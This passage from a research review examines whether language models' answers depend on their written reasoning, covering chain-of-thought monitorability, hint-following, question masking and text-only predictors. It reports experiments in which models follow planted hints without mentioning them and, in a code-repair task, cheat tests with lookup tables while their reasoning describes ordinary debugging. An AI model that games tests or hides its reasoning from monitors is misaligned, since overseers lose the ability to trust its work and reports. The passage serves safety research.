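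The effect sizes, however, show that training did not make the answer depend more on the reasoning. Random reasoning removed 61.2% of the model's accuracy on average before training and 58.7% afterwards. The improvement came from the suggestion, whose average effect fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. On LogiQA it fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, but that was enough to make it statistically insignificant, so the task then counted as a causal chain. On addition, the effect grew from 7% to 20%.

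The training seems to have taught the model to ignore irrelevant text. Fu and colleagues also added useless numbers to problems from MATH500, a test set drawn from MATH. With these numbers added, the model lost 39% of its accuracy before training and about 17% by the end. Distractions in the question therefore have less direct influence on the answer. But a model can ignore a bad suggestion and still solve the problem directly from the question, without relying on its stated reasoning.

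### Hints and monitors

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) asked whether outcome-only training makes reasoning easier to monitor. They put hints into prompts and had a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced ones that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% gives a score of 0.60.

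They trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of data for 800 steps. The best score in the first 300 steps was above the starting score for every kind of data, by 0.06 for science problems and 0.17 for exercises in following detailed instructions. Later gains were smaller, and the score for mathematics fell. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this pattern, because the early gain is measured up to the best early score and the later gain from that score.

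Adding 600 steps of instruction-following exercises after training on other data raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64. In a separate experiment, the smaller model scored much lower after training on problems it rarely solved than after training on easy ones, 0.21 against 0.39. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded too rarely to settle into consistent ways of reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested a similar explanation with expert traces.

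Higher monitoring scores went along with less random outputs and more attention to the prompt. Attention is how a language model weights earlier text as it writes. Attention from the answer to the reasoning was lower, however, in the versions with higher scores, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from stronger reliance on the reasoning.

Their evidence on this point is mixed. They acknowledge that attention weights are a poor guide to cause and effect. They also tested dependence more directly, by editing the end of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed to match. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the versions with high monitoring scores also tended to do well on this test. In the smaller model, the link varied from task to task.

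### Removing one step at a time

The strongest claim in favour of reinforcement learning comes from Basu and Chakraborty's *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a survey of 16 models. They removed one sentence at a time from each solution, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call step necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it recovered its original answer, which they call step sufficiency.

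On GSM8K, step necessity was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91% to 93% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, o4-mini scored 88% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.1%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning separates models that use their steps from models that only display them.

The grouping of models does not support this well. Both DeepSeek models in the "RL-trained" group were distilled from a model trained with reinforcement learning but were not trained that way themselves. Fu and colleagues found that a distilled model of this kind had no better causal structure than an ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base. Grok-4's developer has not said how it trained the model. Basu and Chakraborty placed Grok-4's reasoning mode in the other group because of how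 it behaved, which makes the comparison partly circular.

The scores for o4-mini look faulty. Its step sufficiency on film reviews was 1.6%. The prompt for that test includes the review, and there are only two possible answers, so random guessing would recover the model's answer about half the time. A score of 1.6% suggests that the model usually returned no answer that the scoring program could read. If this also happened when a sentence was missing, the program would have counted those cases as changed answers and inflated step necessity.

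A fault of this kind occurred elsewhere in the survey. The program that extracted answers from a news classification task at first misread Claude Opus's output, which produced a step necessity of 73%. The figure fell to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program.

They also propose their own reward, which drops a random step during training, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if the answer stays the same. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 GSM8K problems, the average reward was −0.14, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness alone. They did not measure step necessity, the property they wanted to improve, after training.

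The model's answers did not appear to become more dependent on its reasoning during the trial. A second version of the method tracks how much the model's answer probabilities change when a reasoning step is removed, and is supposed to intervene if the change is too small. The change, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, stayed at 0.0000035, so removing a step made almost no difference. The safeguard could never have intervened, because its threshold was −0.05 and this divergence cannot be negative.

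### Tasks, models or measures

Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Yu and colleagues started from the same model as Fu and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. The order of training cannot fully explain it either, because supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning made answers depend more on the stated reasoning in the puzzles but lowered the pass rate in the planted-error test.

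The effect of training depends on the task. With the same model and training method, CIR fell on some puzzles and rose on others, largely according to whether reasoning helped. Studies will therefore tend to find that answers don't depend on the stated reasoning when they train on problems the model can solve directly, and that answers do depend on it when written steps make a large difference.

Different measures can give opposite results even on similar problems. On hard MATH problems, Yu and colleagues saw CIR more than double. On MATH500, Fu and colleagues found that the accuracy lost when random reasoning replaced the model's own fell from 90% to 73% over training. The comparison is imperfect because the training data and the difficulty of the test problems differed. But the two measures also respond differently to the same model. CIR rises when the answer becomes likely later in the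 text, while a model that gets better at solving problems directly loses less accuracy when its reasoning is replaced.

Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from treating different properties as one. The planted-error test mainly detects incoherence, the causal-chain labels changed because the models resisted suggestions better, and the monitoring score reflects whether a reader can tell that the model used a hint. A model can improve on any of these without its answer depending more on its reasoning. In the truncation tests, which measure dependence most directly, outcome-only training raised it on some tasks and lowered it on others. These results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters and reasoning of about a thousand tokens, so they may not hold for the far larger models now in use.

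### What the large laboratories say

As of early December 2026, no large laboratory appears to have said publicly that it rewards its released models for depending on their reasoning. The laboratories' public work is mostly about whether monitoring will keep working. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to monitor reasoning fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines whether training can improve faithfulness. Xiong and colleagues cite it as a case where early gains from outcome-only training did not last.

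The outlook has become less hopeful in 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape the text at will has more trouble hiding things in it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this control. It also found that better base models can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

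Outside observers report similar changes. Constantin wrote in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

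If stronger models can solve more problems without written reasoning, a reward for correct answers alone gives them less incentive to use it, as happened on the easier puzzles. That strengthens the case for an auxiliary reward. But rewarding the reasoning text has a known risk, because a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor can learn to write what the monitor accepts. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to avoid this by adding a training stage with a mutual-information reward and no monitor. They report that this stage made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, and that it also improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor.

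## Experiments in which the answer predictor sees only the reasoning text

The simplest way to block the direct route from question to answer is to have one model read the question and write reasoning, then have a predictor answer from that text alone. The predictor can be a separate model, or the same model run again on a prompt without the question. Because it never receives Q, the condition p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R) holds automatically. It also reads only the written text, so information about the question cannot leak through hidden states, as it can with attention masks. The design does not guarantee that the predictor can still answer well, or that the text contains reasoning rather than just the answer.

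### Explain-then-predict pipelines

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this experiment in *e-SNLI*. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They collected human explanations for a large set of sentence pairs, trained one network to write an explanation for a pair, and trained another to choose the label from the explanation alone. The best such pipeline reached 81.7% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for a network that chose the label first and explained it afterwards. In a sample of correctly labelled pairs, however, 64% of the pipeline's explanations were correct, compared with 35% of the other network's. Part of that gain came from a stronger explanation network, since a pipeline with a weaker one scored 50%.

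The second network picked the right label from the human explanations 96.8% of the time. The annotators had known the label and had been told to write explanations that made sense on their own. Camburu and colleagues point out that some explanations fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". They also noticed that annotators used stock phrases for particular labels, such as "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." for pairs where the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. They had the most formulaic explanations rewritten, but a network could still learn to recognise a label from phrasing without following the argument.

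Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argued that pipelines in which the predictor sees only the explanation are poorly suited to reasoning tasks. One of their examples asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation, written to accompany the question, is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A predictor that sees only the explanation and the options has to guess the question. Giving the predictor the question as well raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% on one version of this commonsense dataset and from 68.6% to 80.8% on another. On e-SNLI, where the explanations are self-contained, the gain was only one percentage point.

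They also object that the explaining model must settle on an answer before it can explain anything, yet is never shown the right answer in training. The predictor's accuracy on the first commonsense set was 53.5% with explanations from a model of this kind and 62.0% with explanations from a model trained to produce answers and explanations together. But the second model's explanations could simply repeat the answer it had already chosen, which weakens the comparison as evidence against the first kind of model. *REV* (2022) notes that the quality score Wiegreffe and colleagues use does not account for this.

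Both problems arise when the writer learns only to imitate human explanations. If training instead rewards the writer whenever the predictor succeeds, the writer can learn to include facts the predictor would otherwise lack.

### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a writer in this way. They use one language model for both jobs, in most experiments Llama 3.1 8B. It writes reasoning with the question in view, and then it predicts the answer from a prompt in which the reasoning has replaced the question. They call this Markovian because the prediction depends only on the current state, here the reasoning text. The reward is:

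reward = ln p(A | R) − ln p₀(A | R₀)

Here A is the correct answer, p is the model in training and R is its reasoning. A frozen copy of the original model, p₀, writes its own reasoning, R₀, and predicts the answer from it. If the model in training gives the correct answer in the Jessie example, 12, a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the reward is ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8, or about 2.1.

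At each training step, the model writes several texts for the same question. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, then makes the above-average texts more likely. All the texts share one frozen baseline, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average, so the algorithm rewards a text for making the answer more probable than the other texts do. A second part of the update trains the model to give the correct answer a higher probability after reading its own text. A Kullback-Leibler penalty keeps the writing close to that of the original model.

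The text also has a maximum length: 50 tokens for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and for SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, 100 for GSM8K, and 150 for MMLU and for sums of fifteen numbers. Viteri and colleagues compared the result with a model trained the same way whose predictor could also see the question:

| Task | Before training | Text only | Text and question |
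|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Fifteen-number sums | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU. The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing among four options, so it probably could not cope with the format. *BOW* (Shen, Xu et al., 2025) tested the same Llama model without extra training, but with the question visible and a majority vote over ten attempts. It scored 73% on MMLU and 89% on ARC-Challenge, well above the Markovian model. The conditions differ, but much of the improvement in the table probably comes from recovering abilities the model already had.

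How well the method works also depends on the model and the task. Qwen3 4B rose from 13% to 72% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 0.5% on the fifteen-number sums, which Llama had nearly mastered.

### Sensitivity to altered text

To test whether answers depended on the reasoning text, Viteri and colleagues deleted words from it, garbled characters, replaced digits, or cut off its beginning or end. They did this at five levels of severity and compared how much accuracy the two trained models lost. The text-only model lost 8.9 points more on average, with a difference of 25 points on ARC-Challenge, about 5 on GSM8K and 4 on MMLU.

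Some of this difference comes from the test's design. After the researchers damaged the reasoning text, the Markovian model had only that text to answer from, while the other model could still read the question. The result therefore doesn't show that training made the Markovian model more inclined to use its reasoning. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the test with the question visible to the Markovian model, as it would be in ordinary use.

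On the fifteen-number sums, garbling 20% of the characters made both models lose about half of their correct answers, even though one of them could see the numbers it had to add. When a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, its answer can depend on the text even without a bottleneck. This fits what Yu and colleagues found with outcome-only training.

The ARC-Challenge results may indicate a weakness. Cutting off the beginning of the text lowered the Markovian model's score by 44 points more than the comparison model's, while cutting off the end lowered it by only 7 points more. One possible explanation is that the text reveals the answer early and the remaining words matter little.

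### Reasoning that ends "so the answer is B"

Suppose Jessie's problem has the options A) 8, B) 12 and C) 16, and a model writes one of two texts:

- "Four packs cost 8 dollars, and 20 − 8 = 12, so the answer is B."
- "Crayons are popular with children, so the answer is B."

A predictor that sees only the text will give B a probability of nearly 1 in both cases, so both earn the same reward. Changing the last letter would not distinguish them either. If the predictor must predict a letter without seeing the options, even an honest solution has to name the letter or copy the options into the text.

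Viteri and colleagues argue that on hard problems a model cannot work out the answer while it reads the question, so it has to use the text for reasoning. This is convincing for the addition problems. In one printed example, the model adds fifteen numbers one at a time, reaches 761, and then writes "The answer is 761." It very likely needed the running totals to get there, but the predictor needed only the last sentence. On a question that the model can solve at once, the reward does not encourage it to write more than that sentence.

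The length limit does little to stop the model from naming the answer in its reasoning text, because an answer to a test question is much shorter than the limit. A tight limit may even encourage this, since a derivation takes more room. The limit works when the target is longer than the text, as in a further experiment where the model had 50 tokens to help predict the next 100 tokens of a Wikipedia article. It also makes it harder for the model to copy out a long question so that the predictor can solve the problem from the copy. In one Wikipedia example, however, the trained model's text was largely a condensed copy of the passage it had just read.

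### Removing the answer

Another countermeasure is to delete the answer before the predictor reads the text. Yu and colleagues remove exact matches, which would catch "12" but miss "a dozen". *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) uses GPT-4o to mask equivalent expressions as well, leaving the answer in place only where the reasoning restates the question.

Reasoning text can still influence other models after explicit answers are removed. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used one model to remove explicit answers from reasoning, then gave other models the problem and the edited reasoning. On medical calculations, the models agreed with one another up to 66% of the time, compared with 25% without any reasoning. They also converged on the same wrong answers, so the reasoning did more than help each model find the correct solution.

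No filter can separate leaking an answer from deriving it, because good reasoning makes the answer obvious. If the text ends in "20 − 8 =", anyone can supply the missing number. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a simulator can predict the answer from it alone, and averages the benefit of leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. It cautions that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. In a text-only design, every text that lets the predictor find the answer is leaking by this definition, so the adjustment cannot identify the bad ones. The score in *RORA* (2024) is designed to withstand leakage and agrees better with human ratings, but it does not check whether an explanation is factual.

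### Using a fresh reader

A model that both writes the reasoning and predicts the answer from it could develop a private code that other models can't understand. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much weaker GPT-2. As Llama's training went on, these models also assigned a higher probability to the correct answer after reading its reasoning. This is good evidence against a private code, but the improvement could come from text that simply states the answer, since even GPT-2 can copy a number that follows "the answer is".

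Shen and colleagues train a model to read a passage and write about what the next word might be. A frozen model that sees only this text then predicts the word, and the reward is the probability it gives to the real next word. *RLP* (2025) uses a similar reward but lets the predictor see the passage as well. Shen and colleagues prove that if such a predictor already extracted everything useful from the passage, the reward would be the same regardless of the reasoning text. Real predictors don't extract everything, so reasoning can still help them, but they can also make predictions without using it.

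Even with a frozen reader, some texts became little more than a short list of candidate words, or a favoured word surrounded by longer prose. Shen and colleagues added a penalty for text that moves the reader's predictions too far from those it would make from the passage itself. People then preferred the text for its coverage of the possibilities in 83% of comparisons, up from 52%. The penalty suits passages with several plausible continuations. It could be harmful on a mathematics problem, because it would pull the text towards the predictions the reader makes before any reasoning.

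Testing a fresh reader is more informative when it receives only part of the text. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of stronger models into ten segments and gave weaker models the problem plus a growing share of the segments. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the complete text brought the weaker models almost level with the stronger ones. But when the weaker models had to answer immediately, they were mostly copying, since 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of first correct answers came before that point, so the earlier steps were useful when the models could build on them.

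Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, turn this idea into a score by averaging weak readers' accuracy over all partial texts. A second score measures whether the readers' success is spread over the text or concentrated at one point, which reveals when a model puts the answer in its first step. The ranking of twelve models stayed similar when the researchers left out every partial text that already contained the answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve but ranked eleventh for usefulness to weak readers. A training method could reward this usefulness directly, but Roytburg and colleagues use it only for evaluation.

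### How the writer reached the answer

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer. They acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct, but they consider this unlikely because of the length limit and the penalty for departing from the original model's writing. These constraints do little to prevent this, because a justification can be short, and ordinary models already write reasoning after settling on an answer, so a model can do the same while staying close to their style. The difficulty of the task is better evidence that the model relies on the text, but it applies only where the model cannot solve the task without writing out its reasoning.

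Other readers' success at predicting a model's answers from its reasoning doesn't prove that the answers depend on that reasoning either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Llama's reasoning improved a judging model's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, which any good solution would supply regardless of how the model had reached its answer.

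The writer still sees the whole prompt, including any cue. Suppose a user remarks that Jessie must have 15 dollars left, and the writer goes along by writing that she had 20 dollars and spent 5 on crayons. A predictor that sees only this text will answer 15, and if someone changes the 5 to an 8, it will answer 12. The predictor's answer depends entirely on the stated reasoning, but that reasoning leaves out the user's remark that led to it.

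## Experiments that block the direct route from question to answer

Deleting the question before the model answers also deletes whatever the model computed while reading it. A milder method keeps the question in the prompt but blocks the direct connection from the question to the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues block this connection while the model is answering. Jia, Benton and Easley leave it open when the model answers, but block or weaken it in the calculations that update the model during reinforcement learning.

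### Attention and masks

A language model keeps a hidden state for every token and revises it layer by layer. Attention is the only step in which one position takes in information from another. From its hidden state, each position computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the key at each position it may read, which gives a score s for each one. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then averages the values using those weights. The weight on position j is:

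w_j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all readable positions k)

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Suppose, to simplify, that a model about to write Jessie's answer can read three things: the question, the reasoning, and the words "the answer is". Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A mask replaces the question's score with minus infinity before the model computes the weights. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the question gets no weight, and the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Ordinary language models already use this kind of mask. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flex Attention* that a causal mask hides later tokens, so the model predicts each word only from what came before it.

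Even without a special mask, answers seem to draw more on the reasoning than on the question. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured attention in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics problems. The answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning and relatively little to the question, though the questions were also short and further from the answer. The direct route could still be a problem despite the low average attention, because a hint may be only a few tokens long and a single head could be enough to copy it.

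A mask also leaves the route through the hidden states open, because the reasoning positions can still attend to the question. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) used this route on purpose in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*. They placed a meaningless "gist" token after an instruction and masked the instruction from every token after the gist token. LLaMA-7B learned to store the instruction in the gist token's hidden states. On new instructions, ChatGPT preferred its output to that of an unmasked model 49.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% for a model that never received the instruction. Training under a mask can therefore teach a model to pass information along without putting it into readable words.

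Ordinary reasoning also leaves useful information in hidden states. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one reasoning token's hidden state led the model to the right answer when copied in. The researchers tried every reasoning token at about half of the layers, and the model could still read the question, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a masked model would gain from such states.

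### Four training sets

CASE, the method of Wang and colleagues, combines fine-tuning with a mask. The fine-tuning uses four sets of examples, shown here with Jessie's problem:

| Training set | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original | "Four packs cost 8 dollars, and 20 − 8 = 12" | 12 | reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual reasoning | original | "Four packs cost 6 dollars, and 20 − 6 = 14" | 14 | answer only |
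| Misleading question | original, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is 15" | as in the ordinary set | 12 | answer only |
| Empty question | removed | as in the ordinary set | 12 | answer only |

A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the reasoning. For the ordinary set, the researchers kept only examples that reached the correct answer. The training objective adds up the losses from all four sets with equal weight.

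In the last three sets, the reasoning is part of the input, and the model learns only which answer should follow from it. If training also rewarded the model for reproducing the reasoning, the counterfactual set would teach it to write that four packs cost 6 dollars, and the empty set would teach it to write a solution to a problem it had never seen.

Wang and colleagues checked the generated examples by giving GPT-5.5 each question with its reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached the intended answer at least 99% of the time, including when counterfactual reasoning led to a wrong answer. The reasoning therefore points clearly to its answer, though reasoning that merely contained the answer would also pass this check.

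The model is fine-tuned without the mask. At inference, it writes its reasoning normally, and the mask then hides the question from every answer token in all layers and heads. On multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible so the model can match its conclusion to a letter.

### Results on four benchmarks

The evaluation combines two tests from Lanham and colleagues with the indirect and direct effects from Paul and colleagues. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how often the answer changes when the researchers replace the reasoning with dots (*filler*, F), cut it short (*early answering*, E), replace it with counterfactual reasoning (*indirect effect*, I) or replace the question with a counterfactual one (*direct effect*, D).

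A low direct effect is better, so the formula subtracts it from 1:

combined score = [F × E × I × (1 − D)]^(1/4)

The formula multiplies the four results, so one very low value pulls down the whole score. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B had an indirect effect of 0.962 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but its combined score was only 0.165 because F was 0.042 and E was 0.029.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. These are the combined scores of the original models and of the same models with CASE:

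| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.165 → 0.646 | 0.279 → 0.637 | 0.401 → 0.674 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.297 → 0.650 | 0.332 → 0.611 | 0.467 → 0.688 |
| StrategyQA | 0.543 → 0.723 | 0.598 → 0.700 | 0.631 → 0.727 |
| LogiQA | 0.563 → 0.700 | 0.542 → 0.708 | 0.692 → 0.759 |

CASE had the highest combined score in all twelve settings, averaging 37% above the best alternative in each. The alternatives were three other fine-tuning methods and the original model. CASE's accuracy averaged 74.9%, compared with 74.8% for the most accurate alternative in each setting and 70.3% for the original models. The gain over the original models probably comes from training on each benchmark's own questions, since the largest gains were on benchmarks where the original models did badly.

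### Training and mask compared

To separate the two parts of CASE, Wang and colleagues ran each of them alone. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

| Version | Filler | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 | 92.2% |
| Training alone | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 | 94.6% |
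| Mask alone | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 | 93.4% |
| Both | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 | 94.4% |

The mask alone accounts for nearly all the gain, and it works on a model with no special training. It raised the combined score in all twelve settings, whereas training alone lowered it in seven. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, training cut the filler score from 0.542 to 0.044, so the trained model almost always gave the same answer when dots replaced its reasoning. Perhaps fine-tuning on the benchmark's questions made the model better at answering them directly.

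Training reliably improved results on the indirect and direct effect tests, the two that most resemble the training data. The researchers used the same prompt to generate counterfactual reasoning for training and for the indirect effect test. The model seems to have learned mostly how to respond to examples like those in its training data.

The mask's large gains on the filler and early answering tests come partly from how the tests work, as with Viteri and colleagues' text-only model. When dots replace a masked model's reasoning, the only useful text it can still read is the list of options. A model guessing among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time, so a filler score of 0.61 does not show that the model became more inclined to use its reasoning.

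The direct effect is better evidence for the mask. The reasoning positions could still attend to the changed question and carry information about it to the answer. With the mask alone, changing the question altered only 1.8% of answers, so on these questions the hidden states rarely overrode the written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also compared masking the question with deleting it. With the same training, deletion gave slightly lower accuracy on ARC-Easy and a combined score of 0.374, against 0.646 for masking. They argue that masking works better because it preserves the hidden states that the model formed while it could read the question. But changing the question still altered 20% of the answers in the deletion version, which is hard to explain because a deleted question should have no effect. Randomness in how the model chose its words may explain part of this, but until someone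 explains the rest, the comparison is weak evidence against deletion.

Neither the mask nor a predictor that sees only the reasoning can distinguish reasoning that derives the answer from reasoning that only states it. In one printed example, the question is which change in the Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle. The model's reasoning goes through the options and picks the deposition of sediments, and the answer gives the matching letter. The answer depends on the sentence that picks this option, but the mask does not affect how the model came to write that sentence.

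### True-or-false questions

The mask works less well on StrategyQA, where the model must judge whether a claim is true. The claim is part of the question, so hiding the whole question leaves the model not knowing what to judge. Wang and colleagues therefore masked only 80% of the question's tokens. The direct effect still got worse for two of the three models, rising from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen. It fell only for the DeepSeek model, from 0.224 to 0.178. The combined scores still rose, because the filler and early answering scores went up by more.

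When they varied the share of masked tokens for Llama, the tests moved in opposite directions:

| Share of question masked | Filler | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.326 | 0.992 | 0.226 | 71.8% |
| 50% | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.294 | 74.4% |
| 80% | 0.930 | 0.834 | 0.480 | 76.6% |
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.746 | 0.650 | 71.4% |

Hiding the whole question produced the largest direct effect of the question here, although it should have produced the smallest. The researchers suggest that a model given too little of the question cannot maintain the right decision when something else changes.

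The scoring also appears to have a problem. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed would repeat its earlier answer about half the time. But for Qwen with CASE, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 99.8% of the answers. The most likely explanation is that the model often gave neither "true" nor "false" and the scoring program counted this as a change, as probably happened with o4-mini in Basu and Chakraborty's survey. If so, the StrategyQA scores are inflated. If the answers were valid, guessing can't explain a direct effect as large as 0.650, and information about the question must have reached the answer through the hidden states of the reasoning.

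### Four changes to the reinforcement learning update

Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from its own attempts. Like Viteri and colleagues, they make responses with above-average rewards more likely. To do this, the software runs each response through the model again to calculate its probability (the forward pass), then works backwards to find how each parameter affected that probability (the backward pass). All four of their changes apply at this stage, so the way the model generates responses and the rewards it receives stay the same.

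The *update mask* hides the prompt from the answer tokens during the forward pass, much as CASE does when the model answers. This creates a mismatch, because the model wrote the response with the prompt visible but the update scores the answer with the prompt hidden.

The *gradient mask* avoids this mismatch by leaving the forward pass alone and blocking the learning signal in the backward pass. Let z be the attention score between two positions, and let G be 1 if an answer token is reading a prompt token and 0 otherwise. The software replaces z with:

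stop(G × z) + (1 − G) × z

The stop function returns its input unchanged, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. Training then cannot directly strengthen attention from the answer to the prompt, although existing attention still works.

*CoT Gradient* updates the model's weights based only on their use at the reasoning positions. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, but the method treats them as constants at the prompt and answer positions. The training signal from the answer can still shape the reasoning because it passes back through the answer's attention to the reasoning.

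*FACT* (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) disturbs the hidden states of the prompt. It uses the sign of the gradient to find the small change that would most increase the training loss, applies that change, and updates the model on the disturbed version. This makes the prompt less reliable as a direct source for the answer. The reasoning positions also attend to the disturbed prompt, so FACT does not target only the direct route.

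### Hinted arithmetic

In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor, and the guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach 75% accuracy by copying it without doing any arithmetic.

Standard reinforcement learning levelled off at about 75% accuracy. The model followed wrong hints increasingly often during training, but its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. All four changes made the number appear in the reasoning much more often, but most also levelled off near 75%, so the models were still using the hint. CoT Gradient did clearly better than the others on problems with wrong hints, which suggests that it partly prevented the model from copying them.

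Counting how often the number appears is a crude measure. When the hint is right, it equals the answer, so a model that ignores the professor and solves the problem will also write that number. A second test gives better evidence. The researchers changed the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change shifted the answer probabilities, using Kullback-Leibler divergence:

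(shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

If changing the number in the reasoning shifts the answer by 0.9 and changing it in the prompt shifts it by 0.1, the difference is 0.8. With standard training, the difference became increasingly negative, meaning the answer came to depend mainly on the number in the prompt. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, it stayed near or above zero, and with FACT it improved less consistently. The three more successful methods moved some of the influence from the prompt to the reasoning. A model could achieve this by copying the professor's number into its reasoning and from there into the answer, but a reader would at least be able to see the number in the reasoning.

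### Code repair

The second experiment gave Gemma3-4B a faulty program and a set of tests, and rewarded it when the repaired program passed the tests. The model could cheat by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. Hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, showed whether the program really worked.

Every version of the model learned to cheat. The pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on the hidden tests. In one printed example, all the versions shown wrote a lookup table even though the prompt explicitly prohibited it.

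After standard training, the model's reasoning almost never showed the lookup table and described ordinary debugging instead. The gradient mask failed in the same way, although it had succeeded in arithmetic, possibly because it blocks only new learning along the direct route and the model's existing attention to the tests is enough to copy them. The reasoning showed the table much more often with the update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient, and CoT Gradient gave the most consistent results. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma3. The pattern also held when a judging model looked for any open sign of the shortcut, not only for matching code.

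In the printed example, the reasoning reveals the shortcut because it contains the cheating program, which the model then repeats as its answer. This resembles the drafting that Anwar and colleagues observed in Lean translation. The answer depends more on such reasoning, but anyone who reads the final program can also see the table, so a monitor learns little more from the reasoning in this task. The reasoning would be more useful for detecting shortcuts that leave no trace in the answer.

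### Cost

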